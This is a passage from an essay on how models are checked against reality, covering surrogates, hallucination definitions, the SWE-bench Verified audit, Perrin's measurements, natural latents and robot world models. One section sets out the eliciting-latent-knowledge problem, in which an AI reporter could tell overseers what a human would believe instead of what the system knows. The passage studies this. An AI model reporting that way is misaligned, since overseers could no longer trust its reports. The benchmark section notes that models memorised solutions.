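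Another axiom is that a fidelity claim must specify the conditions it covers. For example, the model y = x is an excellent substitute for y = sin x at 0.1 radians, where it is 0.2 per cent too high, but not at 1 radian, where it is 19 per cent too high.

The sixth axiom, that a surrogate always has lower fidelity than the model behind it, is more doubtful. A surrogate is a fast model that engineers fit to the outputs of a slow one. Taylor and colleagues think of fidelity as retained information, and a surrogate can't add information to the outputs it learned from. But it can still be more accurate than the slow model. Suppose a slow simulation scatters randomly around the right answer, with a typical error of 2 degrees. The average of 100 independent runs will have a typical error of only 0.2, and a smooth curve fitted to many runs can reduce the error in the same way. An engineer who used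 the simulation as her only referent would never discover this, because no surrogate can match the simulation better than the simulation matches itself.

### Hallucination and the reference world

Language model researchers use "hallucination" for false or unsupported statements, but they disagree about what the statements have to conflict with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true of the actual world but contradicts the passage.

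Their definition requires an evaluator to specify:

- a "reference world model", W, with possible states, possible histories and rules about which combinations of the two are allowed;
- a view function, for the part of W that is relevant and available to the model;
- a conflict policy, P, for deciding which source wins when sources disagree.

W and P together determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. In the Holmes case, the answer is a hallucination if the passage takes priority over real-world facts, but not if those facts take priority over the passage. The definition is useful because anyone who reports 40 per cent fewer hallucinations has to name the reference they used.

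It is less clear whether W is the world or a description of it. In an example on the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, W consists of real-world facts from authoritative sources, and the policy is that these override the model's memory. But in their limitations section, Liu and colleagues accept that open-ended questions have no complete reference world. An evaluator has to use something like a dated copy of Wikipedia instead, which changes the goal from absolute truth to "referential consistency".

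Suppose the copy gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, but the bridge opened in 1932. By the definition, a model hallucinates if it answers "1932" but not if it answers "1931". That is the right result if the task was to summarise the article, because the article is then the target, but the wrong one if someone wanted to know about the bridge.

As with the weather, the evaluator can reduce the effect of the copy's errors by allowing for its error rate. To estimate that rate, someone has to check a sample of the copy's claims against other evidence, such as newspapers from 1932. Liu and colleagues also recommend that references have versions. Editors would need new versions even if everyone agreed with the old one, because the old one might contain mistakes and would lack any bridges opened since.

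### Answer keys that were wrong

SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability with 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system gets the code and a description of a fault and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82, which make up 16 per cent of the benchmark.

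- In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix did not need. One problem asked for type hints to appear in a diagram of a program. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a fix that draws the right diagram fails if its author chose another name.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and covered things the description left out. One description asked only for a missing solution to equations such as x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17), where 0 is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17. The tests also checked fixes for two other faults.
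- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

Some systems passed flawed tests because they had memorized details of the solutions. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or problem details from memory. A match between M and R is poor evidence about either of them if M learned its answers from R. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

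A reference that can be wrong must be wrong about something, and in the first example the tests were wrong about which fixes work. Anyone can run the repaired program on code with type hints and see whether the hints appear in the diagram. The second example supports the objector more, because the auditors found that flaw by comparing two texts, the tests and the description. Whether a fix is correct also depends on what people asked for. But once they have asked for a diagram with type hints, their opinions don't determine whether a program draws one.

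A defender of the truth claim can reply that the old tests were "wrong" only because they disagreed with a reference people now prefer, the auditors' judgment. On that view, a fix that drew the right diagram but failed the tests was incorrect in 2024 and became correct in 2026, although its code had not changed. The defender could avoid this by appealing to the best reference anyone will ever have, but then Volpe's point about long-run surveys applies, and correctness is no easier to check than before.

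The audit also left out the 362 problems that o3 consistently solved. Some of their tests may accept bad fixes, but OpenAI chose problems by looking for cases where the model's answers failed the tests, and this method doesn't detect tests that wrongly accept an answer.

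## Agreement between independently built models

Even if every check compares one model with another, agreement among many models could still be evidence about the world. The best-known argument that it is comes from the physicist Jean Perrin. In *Atoms*, Perrin (1916) listed thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance, such as 22.4 litres of a gas at 0 °C and normal pressure.

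### Thirteen ways to count molecules

One method uses radium, which emits helium atoms. Each atom makes a flash on a screen, so physicists can count them. A gram of radium emits about 34 billion atoms a second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year, and a year's worth forms 39 cubic millimetres of gas. Since 22.4 litres is about 574,000 times that volume, N is about 6.2 × 10²³.

Another method uses grains of resin in water. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin assumed that grains visible under a microscope behave in the same way, like very large molecules. For a small difference in height h,

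n′/n = 1 − Nwh / RT,

where n and n′ are the concentrations of grains at the lower and upper levels, w is the weight of a grain in the water, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. Suppose w is 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons and the grains are 2.2 per cent scarcer a thousandth of a millimetre higher up. At 20 °C, RT is about 2,437 joules, so N is about 6.7 × 10²³.

Perrin's other methods used the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the light from hot furnaces, among other things. The thirteen values ranged from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. Perrin concluded that this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

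Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, describe how the philosopher Stathis Psillos turned this into a calculation. Let p be the probability, before the experiments, that matter consists of atoms. Let f be the probability of Perrin's result if it doesn't, divided by the probability of the result if it does. The probability of atoms after the experiments is then

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

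If p is 0.2 and f is 0.001, the result is 0.996. It depends almost entirely on f, that is, on how surprising the agreement would be if there were no atoms.

### What did the agreement show?

van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, thinks this misdescribes what Perrin achieved. On his account, physicists wanted every important quantity in a theory to have a value that they could determine by measurement, and they wanted different ways of determining it to agree. The measurements may rely on the theory itself. For example, hanging two weights over a pulley and timing their fall gives the ratio of their masses, but only to someone who assumes Newton's laws. Similarly, all thirteen calculations assume that there are molecules to count. Perrin showed that the theory passes this test, which van Fraassen calls empirical grounding, and that it was a good direction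 for physics.

Passing wasn't automatic, because the results of measurement are, as van Fraassen says, "up to nature". In the nineteenth century, the simplest molecular theory implied that two ways of measuring a gas's heat capacity should give figures in the ratio 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4.

Perrin himself pointed out that one can remove N from the thirteen equations, leaving twelve that relate observable quantities to each other. For instance, someone who measures the light from a furnace can predict how fast grains will spread through water. An empiricist can accept all twelve equations and suspend judgment about molecules.

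A realist will ask why furnaces and grains should be related at all. The question seems fair here, because we would expect the relation if molecules exist and would find it very surprising if they didn't. *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* (2024) notes that philosophers still disagree about how strong the evidence was. But the realist doesn't have to accept everything Perrin assumed, such as that molecules are hard elastic balls. Chen and Hricko argue that the experiments supported only a minimal belief in separate particles too small to see, because being able to count the particles in a given amount of a substance is a good reason to think they exist.

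The agreement was also much better evidence for the existence of molecules than for the value of N. Four of the thirteen values came from closely related methods, based on the random motion and settling of grains. They lie between 6.5 and 6.9 × 10²³ and average 6.8 × 10²³, about 13 per cent above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³.

Neither side in this dispute thinks that molecules exist *because* the measurements agree. They disagree about how much the agreement is evidence for.

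### The territory as the class of its maps

Jonathan Gorard, a mathematician and co-founder of the Wolfram Physics Project, argues that people never observe reality without some theory, so it makes sense to talk about reality only relative to models. Each model keeps some features and drops others. He concludes that objective reality is equivalent to all the models consistent with the data, together with the relations between them, and contains no more information than they do.

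Gorard compares this to the Yoneda lemma in category theory, the study of objects and the arrows between them. The lemma implies that all the arrows into an object, together with how they fit together, determine the object up to isomorphism. For example, a plan might show four rooms as dots in a ring, joined by arrows that stand for one-way doors. Fitting a single dot into the plan in every possible way shows only that there are four rooms, and doing the same with a single arrow shows only that there are four doors. But a dot can also sit at the tail or the head of an arrow, and these two placements show which room each door leads out of and which it leads into. Combining this information with the rooms and doors recovers the whole plan.

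This illustrates well how incomplete maps can add up to a complete one. It gives less support to the claim that there are only maps, because each view is a way of fitting something *into the plan*. The lemma starts with an object and shows that views can capture it.

It is also hard to specify which maps belong to the class. If the class contains the maps of the office, then the office determines its members. Gorard uses consistency with the data instead, but a map with a cavity behind an unopened wall and a map with solid brick there can fit the same data. If the class includes both maps, it doesn't determine whether there is a cavity, and if it includes only the correct one, its definition already relies on the notion of accuracy.

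Gorard also needs to explain what makes two maps consistent with the *same* data. If the data are another model, such as an old floor plan, then every mistaken plan has its own class of maps and its own territory. If the data are laser pulses returning from a wall, the class depends on the wall, which isn't a map. He could include all the data anyone might ever collect, but what people would find by drilling into it presumably depends on the wall too.

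### Hidden variables that translate

A more modest project is to find out which features different models are bound to share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

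- Mediation: Λ works like a Markov blanket between X₁ and X₂, so once someone knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small ε.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. Someone can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one chunk give them almost no information about the details of a distant one.

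If Λ is natural, it is a function of any hidden variable of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, and redundancy means that Λ is something they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Alice can translate in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ.

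Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, and seeing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. If the bias towards heads is 0.7, a majority of heads is practically certain, but if it is 0.51, heads will be the majority only about three times in four.

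If Bob tracks the bias and Alice tracks the majority, he can nearly always translate his variable into hers. She can't translate back, because "mostly heads" is consistent with a bias of either 0.6 or 0.9. The majority is redundant but not a mediator, so it isn't a natural latent. The bias comes close to meeting both conditions, because either batch gives about the same estimate of it.

The theorem compares two models by design. It assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, but not that their predictions are right. If someone secretly swaps the coin for a different one between the batches, Alice and Bob will both wrongly expect the second batch to resemble the first. Their variables will still translate perfectly because their predictions still agree.

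The theorem does help with programs that produce the same output in different ways. In the program that prints fair coin tosses, the hidden switch fails the redundancy condition because no output reveals its position, so there is no reason to expect two good predictors to share it. Whether a coin has a bias that both batches reveal depends on the coin. Natural latents can therefore explain why accurate models would agree, but we can't use them to infer accuracy from agreement.

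### Translating goals and answers

An agent may also need to translate between its own old and new models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. Its goal is defined only in terms of the original four, so it has to work out which of the five to aim for.

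de Blanc's method looks for two mappings, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the effect of moving right in the new model, the agent translates its position into the old model, moves right there and translates the result back. The method adjusts both mappings to minimise the difference between this prediction and the new model's own, and also compares what the models say the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one. The middle position mapped to each of the old model's two middle positions with a probability of about one half. The goal therefore stayed at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

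de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also takes for granted that the new model is better, which the agent has to learn from the corridor. His reason for expecting a good translation is that two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and so resemble each other. That is plausible for accurate models, but the reverse inference, from resemblance between models to resemblance to reality, needs a separate argument.

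In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center set out in 2021, the reference is a person's model. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers "Is the diamond still there?", but they can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter could fit those cases either by translating what the system has inferred about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the video would say.

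If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the two reporters will disagree, and the person watching will believe the wrong one. Agreement with the human model is therefore a poor test precisely when the AI system knows more, just as the floor plan was for a robot that had seen the partition in its new position. A natural latent might guarantee that some translation exists, but not that training will find it.

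### Do neural networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) conjectures that networks trained by different people arrive at similar representations, and that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive the convergence. It treats images and text as projections of one underlying reality, and claims that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of it.

To test whether independently built models agree, researchers show photographs to an image network and their captions to a language network, then measure how similar the two sets of internal representations are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. If a network represents each item with thousands of numbers and there are few items, some patterns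 will match by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the photographs. They repeated the whole comparison many times with shuffled captions, including the choice of the best layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data gave. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared.

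One measure of local similarity is how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. With 1,000 items, unrelated networks would share only about 1 per cent of these neighbours. The image and language networks still shared significantly more than chance, so the same items tend to be near each other in both, though the distances between them do not match.

These tests mostly concern images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that the extension to models that predict the results of actions remains largely unexplored. This gap matters because two networks can both represent a photograph of a door as similar to a photograph of a gate, even if neither can predict what happens when someone pushes the door.

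Critics also question what convergence would show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the modest claim that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data from the stronger claim that they are recovering the structure of reality. It argues that the stronger claim needs an account of what determines a representation's content. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic view unmotivated. It objects, among other things, that representations can converge only on another representation. This seems hasty, because surveyors' plans of a building can become more alike as each matches the building more closely, even though the building isn't a plan.

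### Agreement from a common source

Surveyors' plans can also become more alike because the surveyors copy each other. Suppose 100 plans each misplace a wall by about 10 cm. The error in their average depends on whether the surveyors tend to make the same mistakes.

| Correlation between the maps' errors | Typical distance of a map from the average | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 1.0 cm |
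| 0.5 | 7.1 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 0.9 | 3.2 cm | 9.5 cm |

The maps in the last row agree most closely with one another, but their average is the least accurate. Someone who sees only the maps can't tell whether they agree closely because they are accurate or because they share an error.

Psillos's formula supports the same warning. With p at 0.2, Perrin's agreement raised the probability to 0.996 because f was tiny. If models share so much that they would agree half as often when wrong as when right, f is 0.5 and the probability rises only to 0.33.

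Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work, including a 2025 study, attributes convergence between neural networks to common factors such as training data, scale and training objectives. Their own correction, which shuffles captions, rules out chance but not a common source. Even networks trained on different kinds of data may have one. People wrote the captions after looking at the photographs, so a language network learns which things people find alike. The agreement still has value, since people group spaniels with terriers partly because the dogs really are similar. But information about the dogs reaches both networks by one route, whereas Perrin's methods used sources as different as radium, resin and the sky.

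Shared design can have the same effect as shared data. Three robots with the same type of laser will all miss a glass partition, even if they never exchange data. Another hundred laser maps would only strengthen the agreement. A robot that measures distances with sound would get an echo from the glass, so its map would differ from all the laser maps.

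## Success in action as a test against the world

If every laser map leaves out a glass partition, comparing the maps will never reveal it, but a robot that relies on one of them may eventually drive into the glass. Pragmatists start from cases like this to argue that people find out how good a model is by acting on it, and that accuracy should be understood in terms of success in action.

### From James to Chang

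Charles Sanders Peirce proposed explaining ideas by the practical difference they make, and William James applied this to truth. In 1907 he wrote that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He required expedience "in the long run and on the whole", so a belief is not true just because it is comforting. Experience, he wrote, has ways of "boiling over" and making people correct their beliefs. John Dewey similarly saw inquiry as a way for organisms to cope with surroundings that often frustrate them.

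*Pragmatism and Realism* argues that James never rejected correspondence. He accepted the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality and asked what agreement consists in. For example, he thought his idea of Memorial Hall was about that building because he could lead someone there and recognise it when they arrived.

*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* argues that comparing models shows only whether they agree, but when people use a model to pursue a goal, "something pushes back". The writer jokingly proposes testing which of several models is best for staying alive by making groups of graduate students live by different ones for 30 days and counting the survivors. According to the essay, the fact that something pushes back is all anyone can say about reality apart from particular models.

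Hasok Chang (2016), in *Pragmatic Realism*, bases a similar view on the coherence of activities. For him, an activity such as riding a bicycle is coherent when its parts work together well enough for people to achieve their aim. Neurath's boat usually illustrates how beliefs support each other, but Chang takes the image literally and asks whether the repairs keep the water out. He says that reality can enter knowledge only through this kind of coherence.

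Chang defines a statement as true in a given situation if people need to believe it to carry out a coherent activity. They can test this by denying the statement and seeing whether the activity still succeeds. Truth then comes in degrees. "Carbon has valency 4", meaning that a carbon atom forms four bonds, helped chemists replace the four hydrogen atoms in methane with chlorine, but for a long time they could not use it to explain carbon monoxide. *Truth* (Chang, 2022) keeps the idea of degrees, and *Realism* (Chang, 2022) describes realism as a commitment to learn as much as possible.

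Chang's case against correspondence is narrower than the essay's. He accepts that people can compare a drawing with the object it shows, because they can look at both. He thinks philosophers go wrong when they extend this to a theory and a world beyond all human experience. An engineer who wants to compare a robot's map with an office is much closer to the case of the drawing.

### Who records the success?

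Readers of the essay pointed out that its argument also applies to success. One described acting for a goal as an experiment that compares two models, a prediction that the action will achieve the goal and a perception of what happened. Another argued that if people reach the world only through models, the essay has to explain testing by action in terms of models too.

Suppose an engineer gives two robots different maps and sends each to deliver 50 parcels. The log lists 48 deliveries for one and 31 for the other. But a sensor in the tray records a delivery whenever the tray becomes lighter, even if the parcel has fallen off. The engineer is still comparing her expectations with a record, as she did with the floor plan. Counting surviving students also requires someone to look at them.

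A pragmatist can reply that an outcome constrains people before anyone describes it. A robot that hits a glass partition stops, whatever its log records. This seems right, and it shows that the world can block an action based on a model without anyone comparing two descriptions.

However, a realist can say the same about measurement. A laser pulse returns from a wall before a surveyor's computer turns the delay into a distance, and a thermometer's resistance rises before a technician calculates a temperature. If this kind of influence gives the pragmatist access to the world, it gives the surveyor access too, and if describing the result afterwards takes that access away, both of them lose it. So using a model gives no more access to the world than checking it by measurement does.

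Chang has less trouble here because he counts measuring as one of the activities that can succeed. But someone still has to judge whether an activity has succeeded. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, argues that Chang gives individuals a lot of freedom in this judgment and is vague about its limits. One of Chang's safeguards is a causal connection between a person's success and mind-independent reality. This is sensible, but a pragmatist who relies on it can't object when a realist says a causal connection ties a thermometer to the temperature of a bath.

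Acting and measuring still differ in practice. Action can reveal errors in things nobody thought to measure, as when a moving robot runs into a cable or a door that opens the wrong way. But an engineer can't work out from a score of 31 deliveries which wall is in the wrong place. Sometimes successes and measurements are the same events, as when a robot's winning bets on a door were also a record of how often it opened.

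### Useful models that are false

A gun designer can safely use Newton's mechanics, because the relativistic correction for a shell moving at 500 metres per second is around one part in a trillion. A satellite navigation engineer needs relativity, because the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels about 11 km in that time. If truth is usefulness, Newton's mechanics seems to be true for the gun designer and false for the navigation engineer. A reader of the essay raised a harder case. Ptolemy's astronomy can predict the planets' positions to any desired accuracy if astronomers keep adding epicycles (circles whose centres move around other circles), but epicycles don't exist.

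One answer is to widen the range of tasks, as James's "on the whole" suggests. Someone who designs both guns and satellites will discover the limits of Newton's mechanics. Epicycles fitted only to the planets' directions in the sky do not determine their distances, so they would be a poor guide for aiming a spacecraft.

But some false beliefs are useful for every task an agent has. Suppose a robot's map shows a wall where a staircase leads down. The robot never drives there and delivers every parcel on its floor. The false belief even passes Chang's test, because a robot that believed the floor was open would fall down the stairs. Chang could reply that a map that shows the stairs is true to a greater degree, since people can also use it to go downstairs. That ranks the maps correctly, but we still want to know why the second map supports more activities, and the obvious explanation is that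 the stairs are there.

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley took the gas we call hydrogen to be pure phlogiston, and correctly predicted that heating a calx (a metal's rust) in it would restore the metal. Chang draws the surprising conclusion that phlogiston was real within its domain of successful use. *Pragmatism and Realism* disagrees, because no substance is always emitted when things burn. The second view seems better, because Priestley's success supports his belief that this gas could restore the metal but gives much less support to the belief that all burning things release it.

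### Explaining content by success

Success in action can help explain what a mental state is about, without replacing truth. In 1927 Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Its behaviour is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that this makes the behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte later extended the idea to all beliefs. On his account, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire behind the action. Philosophers call this approach success semantics.

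This changes how we should describe the robot near the stairs. Its internal state makes it steer away from a place, which is useful if and only if driving there is unsafe. So the state means "don't drive here", and it is true. That is plausible if the robot does nothing else with the information. The same reasoning could help evaluators work out what a number inside a trained network stands for.

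It also keeps truth separate from usefulness. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that a corridor is blocked. The false belief is still useful if the robot takes a detour and avoids a wet floor it didn't know about.

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses an objection to Whyte's version, which is that actions depend on several beliefs at once. Someone who wants cookies may rightly believe that they are in the cupboard but fail to find them because of a false belief about which room the cupboard is in. Defenders answer that the same belief contributes to many actions alongside different beliefs, so its content can be worked out from all those actions together, like an unknown in a set of simultaneous equations.

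The other objection is that if the cupboard is locked, the person could fail even though all her beliefs about the cookies, cupboard and kitchen are true. Whyte says that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay argues that adding this belief doesn't answer the objection. If the belief is only the attitude a person needs in order to try, its truth doesn't guarantee success. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

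Nanay therefore limits the theory to simple states that directly guide movement, and notes that Ramsey had not meant it to cover beliefs people express in words. González de Prado Salas argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that the revised versions leave the main problems unsolved. Even if the limited theory works, it covers only part of a world model. It may explain a state that steers a robot around a chair, but probably not a forecast of how a deer herd will respond to contraceptives.

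### Does accuracy explain success?

*Pragmatism and Realism* develops James's example into an argument for realism. Suppose someone who knows Memorial Hall is taken to streets she has never seen and finds her way back with a map. She matches the map's symbols to the streets around her and uses the relations between the symbols to choose her route. The natural explanation of her success is that the symbols stand for parts of the town and the map correctly shows how those parts are related.

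The unfamiliar streets matter, because she could have followed a familiar route by memorising a list of turns. The argument also depends on the success being "world-adjusting", meaning that people use a representation to reach goals they could not reach before. The paper distinguishes this from "cultural" success, in which doctrines and tunes can spread widely without being true.

The essay had already challenged this inference by questioning whether anyone can know that success is a good sign of accuracy without an independent way to judge accuracy. An engineer could test the inference by surveying some buildings, making maps with errors of known sizes, and seeing how well robots do with each map. She could also swap two corridors on a good map and check whether the robot gets lost. Her surveys are measurements, so this won't satisfy someone who thinks we never learn about buildings from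 measurements. But a pragmatist who thinks we do learn about buildings from deliveries has no good reason to take that position.

Another criticism concerns the order of explanation. On Chang's view, people call statements true because coherent activities rely on them, so truth can't explain why those activities are coherent or why they succeed. Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a similar problem for success semantics, arguing that if success defines content, content is too closely tied to success to explain it. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends such explanations. One way to defend them is to distinguish the many actions that fix a state's content from the single success that someone wants to explain. If a symbol stands for a certain street because of how people have used it for years, what it stands for can still help explain why a visitor found her way today.

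Critics also say that anyone watching the map-user describes her success in their own categories, as does anyone watching that observer. *Pragmatism and Realism* accepts this and says that people eventually have to settle on a way of talking, but replies that different categories need not conflict. A geologist and a walker may draw Manhattan's boundary in different places and report different areas, and both can be right because they have measured different pieces of land.

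A more serious difficulty is that some theories, such as the phlogiston theory, were successful for a time but turned out to be wrong about what exists. Agents can also succeed without much of a model, like a go-kart that gets around a track by bumping into the walls. Success across unforeseen tasks is therefore good evidence of accuracy about whatever those tasks depend on, but it can leave a model's other claims untested.

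### Robots in generated videos and on hardware

Robotics researchers now test world models by checking whether they predict a policy's success. A policy is a program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Running policies on real robots is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers run them inside a world model, which is trained to generate what the cameras would show next. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the main goal as agreement between a policy's results in the world model and in reality.

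Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tried this with the video generator Veo in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team trained Veo on robot data and had it generate eight-second videos showing four camera views. They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scenes and instructions. People judged whether the robot in each video succeeded. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including the tests described below. In familiar scenes, the videos ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates they predicted were too low.

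The researchers then edited the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt them with real objects. For the best policy, Veo predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most, and the results of the real trials were broadly similar. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only a handful of conditions. With four conditions, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7 per cent of the time.

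Veo was less useful for ranking policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly with them. It also had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

Four studies from 2026 also compared learned simulators with real robots: *PlayWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026).

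| Study | Real-world tests | Correlation between predicted and real success |
|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | 20 runs for each policy | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policies and tasks | 0.95 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 60 scenes for each of 12 pairs of policies and tasks | 0.89 (average over tasks) |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 90 sessions for each of six policies | 0.98 |

A high correlation can hide large errors. In *ProWorld*, a version of the model trained without examples of failure had a correlation of 0.93. But according to the line fitted to its results, it would predict a success rate of about 26 per cent for a policy that really succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Adding failures to the training data reduced the predicted rate to about 19 per cent. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also reports that both world models it tested made tasks easier than they really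 were, the opposite of Veo's error.

The real success rates are uncertain too. With 20 runs, a policy that truly succeeds half the time will typically score between about 39 and 61 per cent, so even a perfect simulator would not match every result. The simulator can also match the real success rate while failing in different ways, for example if objects vanish from the generated video as often as they slip from the real gripper. *PlayWorld* therefore compared the kinds of failure as well as their frequency.

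The highest correlation comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, which used an easier test than the Veo study. Its model received the first image and the policy's recorded sequence of actions, whereas in the Veo study the policy chose its actions in response to the generated images. If a real robot misses an object and reaches for it again, the recorded actions may reveal the miss. GPT-5 also judged success from the generated videos, so the predicted success rates depend partly on another model's judgment.

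Other studies use references further from the hardware. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) takes its real-world success rates from an earlier publication. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as the LIBERO simulator, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points, while a comparison model underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) also used simulator results, and found that the baseline model often showed robots completing grasps that had failed. The last two studies measure success in a simulator, so they don't show whether a real robot arm would pick up a cup. A claim of success, like a claim of accuracy, therefore needs to specify which world it refers to.

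When the robots are real, the reference is a list of success rates that people or software recorded. A correlation compares this list with another list of numbers, as in the definition claim, and someone could have misjudged a run, as in the checking claim. But the success rates also depend on whether the gripper held the object, and changing the video model would not change that.

The Veo study also used its simulator to look for behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke on purpose. When a generated scene contained a person's hand and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved towards the block and touched the hand. When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it closed the lid without moving them. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such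 predictions would be correct, but the simulator had predicted specific mistakes before anyone saw the real robot make them.
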